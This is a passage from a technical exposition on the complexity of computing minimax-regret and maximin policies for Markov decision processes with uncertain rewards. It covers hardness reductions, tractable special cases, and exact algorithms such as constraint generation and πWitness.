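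An example with three variables shows the effect. The clauses (x₁, x₂, x₃), (x₁, x₂, not x₃) and (x₁, not x₂, x₃) are all satisfied when x₁ is false and the other two are true, so M = 1. Adding (not x₁, x₂, x₃) rules out the last remaining assignments. The four conditions together then require |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| ≤ 1, so M drops to 1/3.

| | First three clauses | All four clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable? | Yes | No |
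| M | 1 | 1/3 |
| Minimax-regret probability of entering | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Minimax regret | 4/3 | 8/9 |
| Maximin probability of entering | 1 | 1 |
| Maximin value | 1 | 1 |

The maximin agent always enters and flips coins inside. This guarantees 1, and no policy can guarantee more, because even an informed agent earns only 1 when y and every xᵢ are 0. The clauses do not affect the maximin agent's behaviour.

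### The published theorems

Two results from the 2000s, which make different assumptions, are usually cited for this hardness. In *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming*, Averbakh and Lebedev (2005) prove that finding a minimax-regret solution is strongly NP-hard for general linear programs in which each objective coefficient lies in its own interval. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in the input are small, as they are in the MDPs above. According to Averbakh and Lebedev, this was the first known minimax-regret problem that is NP-hard with intervals but solvable in polynomial time when the input lists the possible objectives one by one.

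*Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009), the standard reference for MDPs, states that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the transitions are known and the rewards are not. Xu's thesis, from the same year, proves that deciding whether a *given* policy has a max regret of at least 1 is NP-complete when R is a polytope.

Xu starts from the problem of finding a vector x of zeros and ones that satisfies the linear inequalities Hx ≤ t. One action in the MDP has a known reward of −1. The alternative leads to states that each have two actions, with rewards −xᵢ and xᵢ − 1. Here x is unknown, and its entries can be any numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy Hx ≤ t. Neither reward can be positive, and the better of the two is 0 only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. The action with the known reward therefore has a max regret of 1 if a zero-one solution exists,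 and less than 1 otherwise.

This shows that *evaluating* a policy is hard. Xu presents it as a stronger finding than the hardness of computing the best policy, but finding the best policy can be easy even when evaluating it is hard. In the coin-flip MDP, the best policy is obvious even though its max regret is NP-hard to compute. Xu's conclusion that computing the best policy is hard is still correct, and the argument with the outside option supplies the missing step.

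Mastin and colleagues prove a similar theorem for combinatorial problems, where the decision-maker selects a set of items, such as the links of a route. Computing the maximum expected regret of a randomized solution is NP-hard if the possible costs can form any convex set, even when the problem is easy with known costs. As in Xu's proof, the hardness comes from conditions that tie the unknown numbers to one another.

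### Interval rewards can be hard as well

A second reduction shows that computing a minimax-regret policy is also NP-hard for an MDP with interval rewards, where each reward has its own separate bounds. This case matters in practice because separate bounds are the simplest thing to ask an expert for. The two standard theorems don't settle it, because Averbakh and Lebedev allow any linear constraints on the decision, whereas an MDP has only its flow constraints, and Xu's proof relies on linked rewards.

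This proof starts from the maximum-cut problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972. Given a graph with m edges, the task is to split the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

The process starts at a random vertex, with probability proportional to its number of edges. The agent chooses "left" or "right", and chance then selects one of the edges at that vertex. Every edge has two end states. For an edge between u and v, going left from u or right from v leads to the first end state, and going right from u or left from v leads to the second. Each end state pays a reward between −1 and 1, independently of all the others, and nothing else pays anything. (Dividing by γ cancels the discount again.)

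An agent that flips a coin at every vertex reaches each end state with probability 1/(2m). Now compare a rival policy that goes left at some vertices and right at the others:

- If the rival makes the same choice at u and v, it reaches the two end states of that edge with probability 1/(2m) each, exactly as the coin-flipper does. The edge adds no regret.
- If it makes different choices, it reaches one of the end states with probability 1/m and never reaches the other. The adversary sets the first reward to 1 and the second to −1, which adds 1/(2m) + 1/(2m) = 1/m to the regret.

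The max regret of the coin-flip policy is therefore the largest possible number of cut edges divided by m. For a triangle, where at most two of the three edges can be cut, it is 2/3.

No policy has lower max regret than the coin-flip policy. Swapping left and right throughout a policy only exchanges the two end states of every edge, and the intervals treat them alike, so the swapped policy has the same max regret. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures gives the occupancy measure of the coin-flip policy. Since max regret is convex in f, the coin-flip policy's max regret is no higher than the original policy's.

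Maximin is trivial here because every policy earns −1 when all rewards are at their lower bound of −1. Random transitions are essential to the construction because they let the choices at two different vertices lead to the same end state.

The same reduction limits how well a fast algorithm can estimate minimax regret. Subhash Khot and colleagues showed in the 2000s that, if the unique games conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 87.8% of the maximum cut unless P equals NP. OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports. Any estimate of minimax regret in this family of MDPs is also an estimate of a maximum cut, so the same limit applies. It applies only to computing the regret value, since the optimal policy here is again to flip coins.

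### Which answers have short proofs?

Posed as a yes-or-no question, the problem is whether the minimax regret is at most δ, meaning that some policy has regret at most δ for every reward. This question is in coNP, so every "no" answer has a short proof. That makes it easier than its form suggests, since questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either.

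Proving that every policy has maximum regret above δ takes a list of rewards, because for any single reward some policy has no regret. For each corner r of R, the policies whose regret at r is at most δ form a convex set, and every policy's maximum regret exceeds δ when these sets have no policy in common. Policies have |S||A| − |S| degrees of freedom, since the flow constraints give one equation per state. By Helly's theorem, if the sets have no policy in common, then some group of at most |S||A| − |S| + 1 of them already has none.

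Checking such a list takes polynomial time. This means computing V*(r) for each listed reward by ordinary planning, then solving one linear program to confirm that every policy has regret above δ for at least one of them. For the two-server problem, with 900 state-action pairs and 90 states, a list never needs more than 811 rewards. For the three-action example, the rewards (1,10,0) and (1,0,8) are enough to prove that the minimax regret is above 4.

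A "yes" is harder to prove than a "no", even when a good policy is known. The reduction from not-all-equal 3-SAT shows that the question is coNP-complete, for example when δ = 1 − 2/(3n). If every "yes" had a short proof, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The linear program for maximin produces a vector y that proves the policy's guarantee, and anyone can verify it with a few multiplications. For a minimax-regret policy, however, there may be no quick way for others to check the guarantee, even when it is correct.

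The short proofs of "no" depend on randomized policies, because a short list of rewards suffices when the sets are convex, and discrete choices don't form convex sets. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) shows that, with interval costs, the minimax-regret versions of many discrete problems are among the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ. Those problems are already NP-complete when the costs are known, unlike planning in an MDP with known rewards, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to deterministic policies.

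### What NP-hardness implies after October 2026

The reductions prove that no polynomial-time algorithm computes minimax-regret policies unless P equals NP. Until recently, they also seemed to show that computing minimax regret takes time exponential in the number of states under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis implied that not-all-equal 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, and the MDP has about one state per variable.

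That argument no longer holds, because the hypothesis has been refuted. OpenAI's algorithm decides satisfiability, for any fixed clause length, in time proportional to 2^(c·n·log log n/√(log n)) times a polynomial, where c is a constant, as Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity. For large n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted an elementary 18-page proof of the refutation, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

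The new algorithm applies directly to the formulas in the reduction, because a not-all-equal clause is equivalent to two ordinary clauses over the same variables, one requiring a true literal and the other a false one. Deciding whether the minimax regret of the coin-flip MDP is 1 therefore takes, in principle, less than exponential time.

The new satisfiability algorithm doesn't give a subexponential algorithm for reward-uncertain MDPs in general, because translating them into formulas can add too many variables, as it does for the travelling salesman problem. Fortnow notes that getting subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP this way would require a much faster satisfiability algorithm. He adds that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true. Minimax regret may therefore need exponential time in the worst case, but the hypothesis is no longer a reason to believe that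 it does.

The case for P ≠ NP has changed less. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints a two-year-old draft that gives two reasons for believing it. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed. The second, which the draft considers more compelling, is that such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP. The first reason now looks weaker, because long failure to find a faster algorithm was also a main reason for believing the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The second is unaffected, since a subexponential algorithm for satisfiability would not give fast algorithms for all of NP.

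## When does the hardness disappear?

In the hard MDPs above, the adversary has exponentially many rewards and exponentially many rival policies worth checking. If either number is small, minimax regret can be computed with a linear program. With interval rewards, a linear program can be enough even when both numbers are very large, provided the MDP has a suitable structure.

### Few rewards to check

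Suppose R is a finite list r₁, …, r_k, perhaps because k stakeholders have each supplied a complete reward function. Ordinary planning gives V*(rᵢ) for each of them, and from then on these values are constants. The agent solves

minimize δ subject to the flow constraints and δ ≥ V*(rᵢ) − rᵢ·f for i = 1, …, k.

With 50 candidate rewards, the two-server problem can be solved by solving 50 ordinary MDPs and then one linear program with 901 variables, 90 equations and 50 regret constraints. Xu proves that the same program works when R is a polytope with k corners, since a policy's regret is largest at a corner.

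A polytope has few corners if the rewards depend on only a few unknown numbers. A delivery robot's reward might be a weighted sum of speed, energy use and damage, with only the three weights unknown. A policy's regret is then a convex function of the weights, so it is largest at a corner of the set of possible weights. If d weights satisfy m inequalities, d of the inequalities hold with equality at each corner. An algorithm can try every choice of d inequalities, solve them as equations for the weights, and discard any point that violates another inequality.

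With three weights and 20 inequalities, there are at most 1,140 corners, however many states the MDP has. For a fixed number of weights d, the number of corners grows no faster than mᵈ, where m is the number of inequalities. This is polynomial in m, but d must be small. With ten weights and 40 inequalities, the bound is about 850 million. If each uncertain reward has its own separate interval, ten rewards give 1,024 corners and 30 give about a billion.

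### Few rivals to check

The rival policy that maximizes regret is always optimal for the reward the adversary pairs with it, so it is nondominated. Suppose a list g₁, …, g_t contains at least one optimal policy for every reward in R. With each gᵢ fixed as the rival, the adversary's problem is an ordinary linear program in r, and the largest of the t optimal values is the exact max regret of f.

To optimize f as well, the agent can use duality as in the maximin program. If zᵢ ≥ 0 and Cᵀzᵢ = gᵢ − f, then r·(gᵢ − f) ≤ d·zᵢ for every r in R, where d is again the right-hand side of Cr ≤ d. The best such bound is exact, so the problem becomes

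minimize δ

subject to the flow constraints on f and, for i = 1, …, t,

Cᵀzᵢ = gᵢ − f, zᵢ ≥ 0, δ ≥ d·zᵢ.

This is Regan and Boutilier's version of a program from Xu's thesis, which instead writes f as a mixture of the t listed policies. Regan and Boutilier's program is smaller when there are more policies than state-action pairs, as there usually were in their tests. Computing minimax regret therefore takes polynomial time in any class of MDPs with polynomially many nondominated policies, since an algorithm can also enumerate those policies in time polynomial in their number.

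Regan and Boutilier counted nondominated policies in random MDPs whose states consist of yes-or-no attributes. When two attributes affected the reward, the average number of nondominated policies rose only from 3.5 to 11.3 as the number of states grew from 4 to 64. The number of attributes affecting the reward mattered much more. With 64 states, the average was 2 for one attribute, 10 for two, 760 for three and 6,116 for four.

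A reward set with few corners can still have many nondominated policies. Patricia Carstensen showed in 1983 that in a shortest-path problem with one unknown parameter, the number of paths that are optimal for some value of the parameter can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the graph, even though a single bounded parameter gives only two corners. Conversely, if 900 rewards vary in intervals so narrow that the same policy is always best, R has 2⁹⁰⁰ corners but one rival is enough. The coin-flip MDP built from a logic formula has many corners and many nondominated policies. Its reward polytope contains every point whose entries are all 1/3 or −1/3, so each of its 2ⁿ deterministic policies is optimal for some reward.

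### Interval rewards on a road map

If a road map has no loops, a linear program with 120 variables can find a minimax-regret policy for 40 junctions with two one-way roads out of each and separate bounds on every road's reward. This works even though the box of possible rewards has 2⁸⁰ corners and the number of nondominated routes can be huge.

Mastin and colleagues proved that, with interval costs, a randomized minimax-regret solution can be computed in polynomial time for any combinatorial problem that can be solved in polynomial time when the costs are known. The theorem covers MDPs with a fixed start, deterministic transitions, no loops and no discounting, because each deterministic policy is then a path that uses each transition at most once. Its occupancy measure therefore contains only zeros and ones, while a randomized policy's entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

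Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on the reward of one road, and let f and g be the probabilities that the agent and a deterministic rival use it. The adversary can set each reward separately. If the rival uses the road, the adversary picks u, and the road adds u(1 − f) to the regret. If the rival avoids it, the adversary picks l, and the road adds −lf. Since g is either 1 or 0, one formula covers both cases:

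g·[u − (u − l)f] − lf.

The bracket depends only on f, so the adversary no longer faces a product of two unknowns. Adding up all the roads gives

max regret of f = V*(r̃) − l·f, where r̃(s,a) = u(s,a) − (u(s,a) − l(s,a)) f(s,a).

One round of ordinary planning with the adjusted rewards r̃ is therefore enough to compute a policy's max regret. An action's adjusted reward is its upper bound if the agent never takes it and its lower bound if the agent always does. In the three-action example, consider the policy that takes actions 1 and 2 with probabilities 5/9 and 4/9. Their adjusted rewards are 10 × 4/9 and 8 × 5/9, which both equal 40/9, and the remaining action's is 1. The largest adjusted reward is 40/9 and l·f is 0, so the max regret is 40/9, as the table of corners showed.

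Finding the best f takes one more step, which replaces V*(r̃) with the textbook linear program for optimal values:

minimize α·v − l·f

subject to the flow constraints on f and

v(s) ≥ u(s,a) − (u(s,a) − l(s,a)) f(s,a) + v(s′) for every s and a,

where s′ is the state that a leads to and v is 0 at the end of the route. *Benchmarking Problems for Robust Discrete Optimization* (2022) uses the same duality step to write a compact program for choosing a fixed number of items. In Mastin and colleagues' more general setting, a second linear program must turn the probabilities into a lottery over complete solutions. An MDP doesn't need it, because the occupancy measure gives the policy directly.

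### Why random transitions break the formula

The formula works because g takes only two values. In an MDP with random transitions, deterministic policies can reach the same state with several different probabilities, depending on the actions they choose in other states.

In the maximum-cut MDP, for example, a rival reaches an end state with probability 0, 1/(2m) or 1/m. Against the coin-flip policy, the end state adds 1/(2m) to the regret if that probability is 0 or 1/m, and nothing if it is 1/(2m). No linear function of g fits these three values, so no adjusted reward can represent the adversary's gain, and ordinary planning can't find the best rival.

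Randomness doesn't bring back the hardness if the MDP is a tree, meaning that only one sequence of actions and chance events leads to each state. The probability that a deterministic policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there is then either 0 or some fixed c, and the formula holds with f/c in place of f inside the bracket. Discounting doesn't bring it back either if every route to a given state has the same length. If the lengths differ, giving each time step its own copy of the state doesn't help, because the copies share one unknown reward and so can't vary independently.

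Limiting each action's occupancy to two values does not remove the hardness unless the rewards are also independent. In the coin-flip MDP built from a logic formula, each action has an occupancy of 0 or 1/n under any deterministic policy, but the formula's clauses link the rewards, which makes computing minimax regret NP-hard.

Mastin and colleagues prove hardness for linked costs by starting with the problem of connecting all the points of a network at minimum total cost without making a loop, which is easy when the costs are known. They then restrict the costs so that each point has at most one zero-cost link in and one zero-cost link out. A zero-cost solution must therefore be a path that visits every point exactly once, and deciding whether such a path exists is NP-hard. Randomizing over solutions does not avoid this difficulty.

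### What randomization contributes

Even on the road map, the problem becomes hard again if the policy must be deterministic. The formula still gives the max regret of any one route, but the linear program may return fractional entries in f, and requiring every entry to be 0 or 1 turns it into an integer program.

Finding the single route with the smallest max regret is strongly NP-hard with interval costs, according to a survey by Aissi, Bazgan and Vanderpooten, *Min-max and min-max regret versions of combinatorial optimization problems*. Escoffier, Monnot and Spanjaard (2007), in *Some tractable instances of interval data minmax regret problems*, show that it remains NP-hard when no two intervals overlap, even though we then know which of any two roads costs more. They also show that the problem is easy if the bounds are whole numbers and the smallest max regret is at most a constant k.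 Their method then takes time proportional to n²mᵏ on a map with n junctions and m roads.

The hardness also disappears when a map has only a few uncertain roads. Aissi and colleagues show that the single route with the smallest max regret is always optimal at some corner of the box, so an algorithm can find an optimal route for each corner and compare these routes' max regrets. With random transitions, the problem is NP-hard even with one unknown reward.

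The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ with total 2B can be split into two groups that each add up to B. The process starts in state i with probability aᵢ/(2B). In each of these states, the agent chooses between a known reward of 1 and a shared end state whose reward lies between 0 and 2. If the agent reaches the shared state with probability q, its regret is q when that state is worth 0 and 1 − q when it is worth 2. The maximum regret reaches its minimum of ½ only when q = ½. A deterministic policy can achieve this only by solving the partition problem, but a randomized policy can do it by choosing each option with probability ½ in every starting state.

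When the candidate rewards form a finite list, two are enough to make both maximin and minimax regret hard for deterministic policies, even without random transitions. Suppose the agent passes through n states and in state i gives aᵢ units to one of two people, with 2B units in total. One candidate reward counts only the first person's total, and the other counts only the second person's. If the first person receives T, the worst-case value is the smaller of T and 2B − T, and the max regret is the larger. The best possible value of each is B, and reaching it again requires an equal split.

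Lutz and colleagues prove a related hardness result for deterministic policies and a finite list of MDPs, by building a list that has a zero-regret policy only if a logic formula is satisfiable. Their proof depends on transitions that differ between the MDPs. When only the rewards differ, a zero-regret policy is easy to find if one exists, by finding any policy that is optimal for the average of the rewards. A zero-regret policy is optimal for every reward on the list, so it is also optimal for their average. Any other policy that is optimal for the average therefore has an average regret of zero, and because regrets are never negative, it has zero regret for every reward on the list.

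Mastin and colleagues also bound how much randomization can lower the max regret in their combinatorial problems. With k candidate cost vectors, the best deterministic solution has at most k times the max regret of the best randomized one. With interval costs, it has at most twice as much, and a solution based on the midpoint costs already stays within that limit.

Neither limit can be improved. For the list, suppose the agent must choose one of k items, where one unknown item costs 1 and the rest are free. Any fixed choice has a max regret of 1, while a uniformly random choice has a max regret of 1/k. For intervals, suppose the agent must choose between two items that each cost between 0 and 1. The lowest achievable max regret is 1 without randomization and ½ with it.

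### Regret against one baseline policy

A designer may care less about the best possible policy than about a particular one, such as the treatment protocol that a hospital already uses. Let b be the occupancy measure of this baseline policy. Replacing V*(r) with r·b changes the agent's problem to

min_f max_r r·(b − f).

Since b is known, the adversary again chooses only r, and the duality step from the maximin program gives

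minimize d·y

subject to the flow constraints, Cᵀy = b − f, f ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

The baseline program differs from the maximin program only in having b − f in place of −f. It is also the program for a short list of rivals with b as the only rival, so a designer can compare the agent with several baselines at once by adding them to the list. The derivation needs known transitions, because otherwise b has a different occupancy measure in each candidate model.

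The agent can always copy the baseline, so the minimum is never above 0. If the minimum is −h, the new policy earns at least h more than b under every reward in R. For example, suppose the baseline in the three-action example is action 2, and the user adds that action 1 is worth at least 1 more than action 2. The program switches to action 1, which guarantees an improvement of at least 1 even though neither reward is known. Maximin ranks actions 0 and 1 equally here because both guarantee a reward of 1, but action 0 could earn 7 less than the baseline.

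The agent loses any limit on how much better a third policy might have done. Without the user's extra information, the program keeps action 2, since switching to either alternative could lose at least 7 if action 2 is worth 8. Action 2 has a max regret of 10, compared with 40/9 for the minimax-regret policy. In general, the new policy's max regret is at most the baseline's max regret minus h, but computing the baseline's max regret is NP-hard.

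The answer also depends on which baseline the designer picks. If the baseline b earns the same amount under every reward in R, as action 0 does, then r·b is constant and the program returns a maximin policy.

### Complexity with uncertain rewards

The table assumes known transitions. "Linear program" and "ordinary planning" both mean that the problem can be solved in polynomial time. "Two-valued occupancies" means that under deterministic policies each action's occupancy is either 0 or one fixed positive number, as on the road map.

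| Possible rewards | Policies allowed | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list, or polytope with a fixed number of parameters | Randomized | Linear program | Linear program |
| Finite list, or polytope with a fixed number of parameters | Deterministic | NP-hard, even with two rewards or one parameter | NP-hard, even with two rewards or one parameter |
| Polytope with polynomially many nondominated policies | Randomized | Linear program | Linear program |
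| Intervals, two-valued occupancies | Randomized | Ordinary planning | Linear program |
| Intervals, two-valued occupancies | Deterministic | Ordinary planning | Strongly NP-hard |
| Intervals, any MDP | Randomized | Ordinary planning | NP-hard |
| Intervals, any MDP | Deterministic | Ordinary planning | NP-hard, even with one uncertain reward |
| Any polytope | Randomized | Linear program | NP-hard; linear program if regret is measured against a fixed baseline |
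| Any polytope | Deterministic | NP-hard | NP-hard |

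## How do exact algorithms find the minimax-regret policy?

When there are only a few candidate rewards, a linear program with one regret constraint per reward finds the minimax-regret policy. When the candidate rewards form a polytope, there are usually too many vertices to list, but most of them don't affect the answer. The standard exact method, constraint generation, therefore starts with a few rewards and adds another only if the current policy's regret under it is higher than under every reward already included.

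### Adding one reward at a time

Regan and Boutilier applied this method to reward-uncertain MDPs in 2009, using a general technique called Benders decomposition. The algorithm alternates between two optimization problems. The *master problem* applies the earlier linear program for a finite list of rewards to the rewards found so far. Its solution is a policy f and a number δ, the smallest max regret any policy could have if the adversary had to pick from that list. The *subproblem* lets the adversary pick from all of R and finds a witness reward for f. If f's regret under the witness reward is above δ, the algorithm adds that reward to the list and solves the master problem again. Otherwise it stops, and f is a minimax-regret policy.

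The stopping test works because the two problems bound the minimax regret from opposite sides. The master problem leaves out most of the constraints, so δ is at most the minimax regret of R. The max regret of f is at least the minimax regret, which is the smallest max regret any policy can have. When δ equals the max regret of f, f is therefore a minimax-regret policy.

The algorithm always stops eventually. A policy's regret is largest at a corner of R, so the subproblem can always return a corner. If the test fails, that corner is new, because f already satisfies the constraints for every listed reward. R has finitely many corners, so the algorithm can't keep adding new ones forever.

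In the three-action example, two rounds are enough if the list starts with the reward (1,10,0):

| Round | Listed rewards | Master policy | δ (lower bound) | Witness reward | Max regret (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,10,0) | Action 1 | 0 | (1,0,8) | 8 |
| 2 | (1,10,0) and (1,0,8) | Action 1 with probability 5/9, action 2 with 4/9 | 40/9 | Either listed reward | 40/9 |

Always taking action 1 has no regret at (1,10,0), so δ is 0 in the first round. Solving the subproblem then shows that this policy has regret 8 if action 1 is worth nothing and action 2 is worth 8. With both rewards listed, the master problem returns the minimax-regret mixture found earlier. No reward in R gives this mixture a regret above 40/9, so the algorithm stops without using the other two corners.

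In any MDP, some set of at most |S||A| − |S| + 1 rewards is enough to raise δ to the minimax regret. This follows from Helly's theorem, by the same argument that limited the length of a "no" proof. For ten states and five actions, 41 rewards are enough, although the box has 2⁵⁰ corners. The algorithm may add many other rewards before it has such a set, and the number of rounds is not guaranteed to stay small. In practice, Regan and Boutilier needed relatively few rounds.

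In most rounds, the algorithm doesn't have to find the worst reward, because any reward at which f has regret above δ gives a useful new constraint. The alternating search may therefore be good enough in earlier rounds, even though it can get stuck at a local maximum. In the last round, the algorithm needs an exact method to establish that no reward gives f regret above δ.

The subproblem is the only source of hardness, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the minimax-regret policy. This follows from a property of the ellipsoid method, which Khachiyan used for linear programming. Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver showed in 1981 that the method can work without a written list of constraints, as long as it has a subroutine that finds a violated constraint whenever there is one.

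### A mixed-integer program for the witness reward

The subproblem maximizes r·g − r·f, where the reward r and the rival policy g are both unknown. Regan and Boutilier avoid the product r·g by representing the rival policy by its value v(s) in each state instead of its occupancy measure.

The textbook linear program for optimal values requires v(s) to be at least as high as the value of every action in s, and then makes v as small as possible. The adversary wants v to be large, so those constraints alone would let v grow without limit. The program also has to ensure that v(s) is no higher than the value of an action the rival actually takes. Choosing that action is a discrete decision, and the program represents it with a binary variable I(s,a), which is 1 if the rival takes action a in state s:

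maximize α·v − r·f

subject to Cr ≤ d and, for every s and a,

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′),

q(s,a) ≤ v(s) ≤ q(s,a) + M(s,a)(1 − I(s,a)),

Σₐ I(s,a) = 1, I(s,a) = 0 or 1.

If I(s,a) is 1, the term with M(s,a) vanishes, so v(s) equals q(s,a). If I(s,a) is 0, the constant M(s,a) is large enough that the upper limit has no effect. These are called big-M constraints. A linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer program.

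M(s,a) must be at least the largest possible gap between v(s) and q(s,a). Regan and Boutilier set it to the value of s with every reward at its highest minus the value of taking a in s with every reward at its lowest. This works even if no single reward function in R reaches either extreme, because M(s,a) only needs to be an upper bound.

Consider the policy that always takes action 1 in the three-action example. The highest value is 10 and the lowest values of the three actions are 1, 0 and 0, so the constants are 9, 10 and 10. If the rival takes action 2, v can be at most 8, and setting r₁ to 0 gives a regret of 8. If the rival takes action 0, the regret is at most 1, and if it takes action 1, the regret is 0. The policy's maximum regret is therefore 8, as in the first round above.

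Solvers usually handle such programs by branch and bound. They first let the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum is at least as high as the true one. If a variable is fractional in the solution, the solver splits the problem into one case where that variable is 0 and one where it is 1. It can discard a case if the relaxed optimum for that case is no better than a solution already found.

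Big-M constraints make this slow because fractional values loosen the upper limits on v. In the example, the relaxed program gives a regret of about 9.4, but the true maximum is 8. Larger values of M loosen the limits further, and M grows as the discount factor approaches 1. With γ = 0.95, M can be up to 20 times the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

The program has one binary variable for each state-action pair. An MDP with ten states and five actions has 50 of them, which can represent nearly ten million deterministic rivals. The two-server problem has 900. The master problem, by comparison, is little harder than planning with a known reward. Regan and Boutilier therefore identify the subproblem as the only bottleneck, and they conclude that the exact method is feasible only for small MDPs. Their tests used random MDPs with five actions, and the running time grew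 faster than linearly with the number of states. (Letting the binary variables stay fractional gives a much faster approximate method.)

Xu independently found nearly the same mixed-integer program. Xu's version uses a single constant M, the highest possible reward times 1/(1−γ). This M is large enough if no reward is negative, and adding the same amount to every reward can remove negative rewards without changing any policy's regret.

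Xu uses a subgradient method instead of a master problem. Each step moves the occupancy measure in the direction of the witness reward and then returns to the nearest valid occupancy measure, with the step size shrinking each time. In the three-action example, starting from action 1, the first four steps alternate between action 2 and action 1, and the fifth gives a mixture. The method produces no lower bound, so there is no simple way to tell whether it has reached the optimum. Every step also needs a witness reward, so the bottleneck remains.

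### One small linear program per rival

In 2010 Regan and Boutilier replaced the mixed-integer program with a set of ordinary linear programs, one for each nondominated policy g:

maximize r·(g − f) subject to Cr ≤ d.

The r with the highest of these optimal values is a witness reward. With interval rewards, a formula replaces the linear program by setting each reward to its upper bound where g(s,a) is larger than f(s,a) and to its lower bound where g(s,a) is smaller.

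Xu and Mannor's earlier method puts all the rivals into one linear program and writes f as a mixture of nondominated policies. Some mixture of this kind always achieves minimax regret, because a policy that is not optimal for any reward in R does worse than some single other policy under every reward in R. Replacing it with that policy would therefore lower the mixture's regret under every reward in R.

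If f is not optimal for any r in R, then a single g beats f for every r in R. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem. Since f is never optimal, max_g r·(g − f) is positive for every r in R, and so is its minimum over R. By the theorem, that minimum equals max_g min_r r·(g − f), so some g satisfies r·(g − f) > 0 for every r in R. Xu gives a longer proof.

Regan and Boutilier compared the methods on random MDPs with five actions and three to seven states, 20 of each size. Each action could lead to at most two next states, and each reward had its own random interval. Constraint generation took roughly a tenth as long with one small program per rival as with the mixed-integer program.

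Xu and Mannor's program took more than 100 seconds when an MDP had over 1,000 nondominated policies, and Regan and Boutilier's more compact version was only slightly faster. Both programs need a separate copy of the dual variables for every rival policy. With seven states and five actions, there are 35 rewards and 70 bounds, so 1,000 rivals require 70,000 dual variables, while the separate programs have only 35 variables each. As the number of states grew, even the mixed-integer method became faster than both large programs.

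The tenfold speed-up seems to leave out the time needed to find the nondominated policies. When Oh and Kim later timed both stages, finding these policies took most of the total time.

### Building the list with πWitness

Regan and Boutilier's πWitness algorithm finds nondominated policies by adapting the Witness algorithm for partially observable MDPs. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, just as the value of a plan in a partially observable MDP is linear in the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, so the same search works with rewards in place of beliefs.

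The algorithm tests small changes to the policies it already has. A *local adjustment* of a policy takes some action a if the process starts in state s, and otherwise follows the policy as before. If the list is incomplete, then for some reward r in R none of the listed policies is optimal. The best of them at r can still be improved there, and the standard theory of MDPs says that some local adjustment improves it. That adjustment earns more at r than every listed policy. An incomplete list therefore always contains a policy with an adjustment that exposes the gap. (The argument assumes that the process can start in any state.)

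The algorithm keeps an agenda of policies whose adjustments it hasn't tested yet:

1. Pick any reward in R, find an optimal policy for it, and put this policy on the list and the agenda.
2. Take a policy from the agenda. For each of its local adjustments, with occupancy measure h, look for a reward at which the adjustment beats every policy g on the list, by solving: maximize δ subject to δ ≤ r·(h − g) for every listed g, and Cr ≤ d.
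3. If the optimal δ is positive, find an optimal policy for the resulting reward r, add it to the list and the agenda, and test the same adjustment again. If not, move on to the next adjustment.
4. Stop when the agenda is empty.

In the three-action example, suppose the list starts with action 1. Changing to action 0 earns more at some rewards, including (1,0,8). If the linear program returns (1,0,8), the algorithm adds action 2, which is optimal there, and tests action 0 again. Action 0 must now earn more than both listed actions at the same reward. It does at (1,0,0), so the algorithm adds it too. No further adjustment succeeds, so the list is complete.

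Every linear program in step 2 either adds a nondominated policy or finishes one adjustment of one policy, so the total running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of nondominated policies. With 64 states and five actions, for example, each policy on the list has 320 adjustments.

Regan and Boutilier timed πWitness on the same random 64-state MDPs in which they counted nondominated policies. Each yes-or-no attribute added a term with two unknown numbers to the reward. Each row of the table gives averages over 20 MDPs, and the last column is the average time divided by the average number of policies.

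| Unknown reward parameters | Nondominated policies | πWitness time | Time per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 s | 0.4 s |
| 6 | 760 | 1,178 s | 1.6 s |
| 8 | 6,116 | 80,642 s | 13 s |

The mean time in the last row is more than 22 hours per MDP. The standard deviation was nearly as large, at 77,635 seconds, so the time varied widely between MDPs. The number of states had much less effect. With two attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds.

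When the number of parameters rose from six to eight, the number of policies grew about eightfold and the running time about 68-fold, close to the square of eight. Each new policy creates more adjustments to test and adds a constraint to every later linear program.

The algorithm can list the policies that are optimal for some reward in R before the user answers any questions. It needs to do this only once, so a long computation may be acceptable. Each answer shrinks R, but any policy that is optimal for some reward in the smaller set is already on the list. Deleting policies that have become dominated then speeds up every later calculation of minimax regret.

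### Crossing from one reward region to the next

Oh and Kim's geometric traversal algorithm finds the same policies without comparing each candidate with the whole list. It uses the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, called the policy's *reward region*. For a fixed deterministic policy π, the state values v are linear in r, and π is optimal when

r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≤ v(s) for every s and a.

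These inequalities involve only π and its own values, and they are linear in r, so each reward region is itself a polytope. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same inequalities to infer a person's possible rewards from their behaviour.

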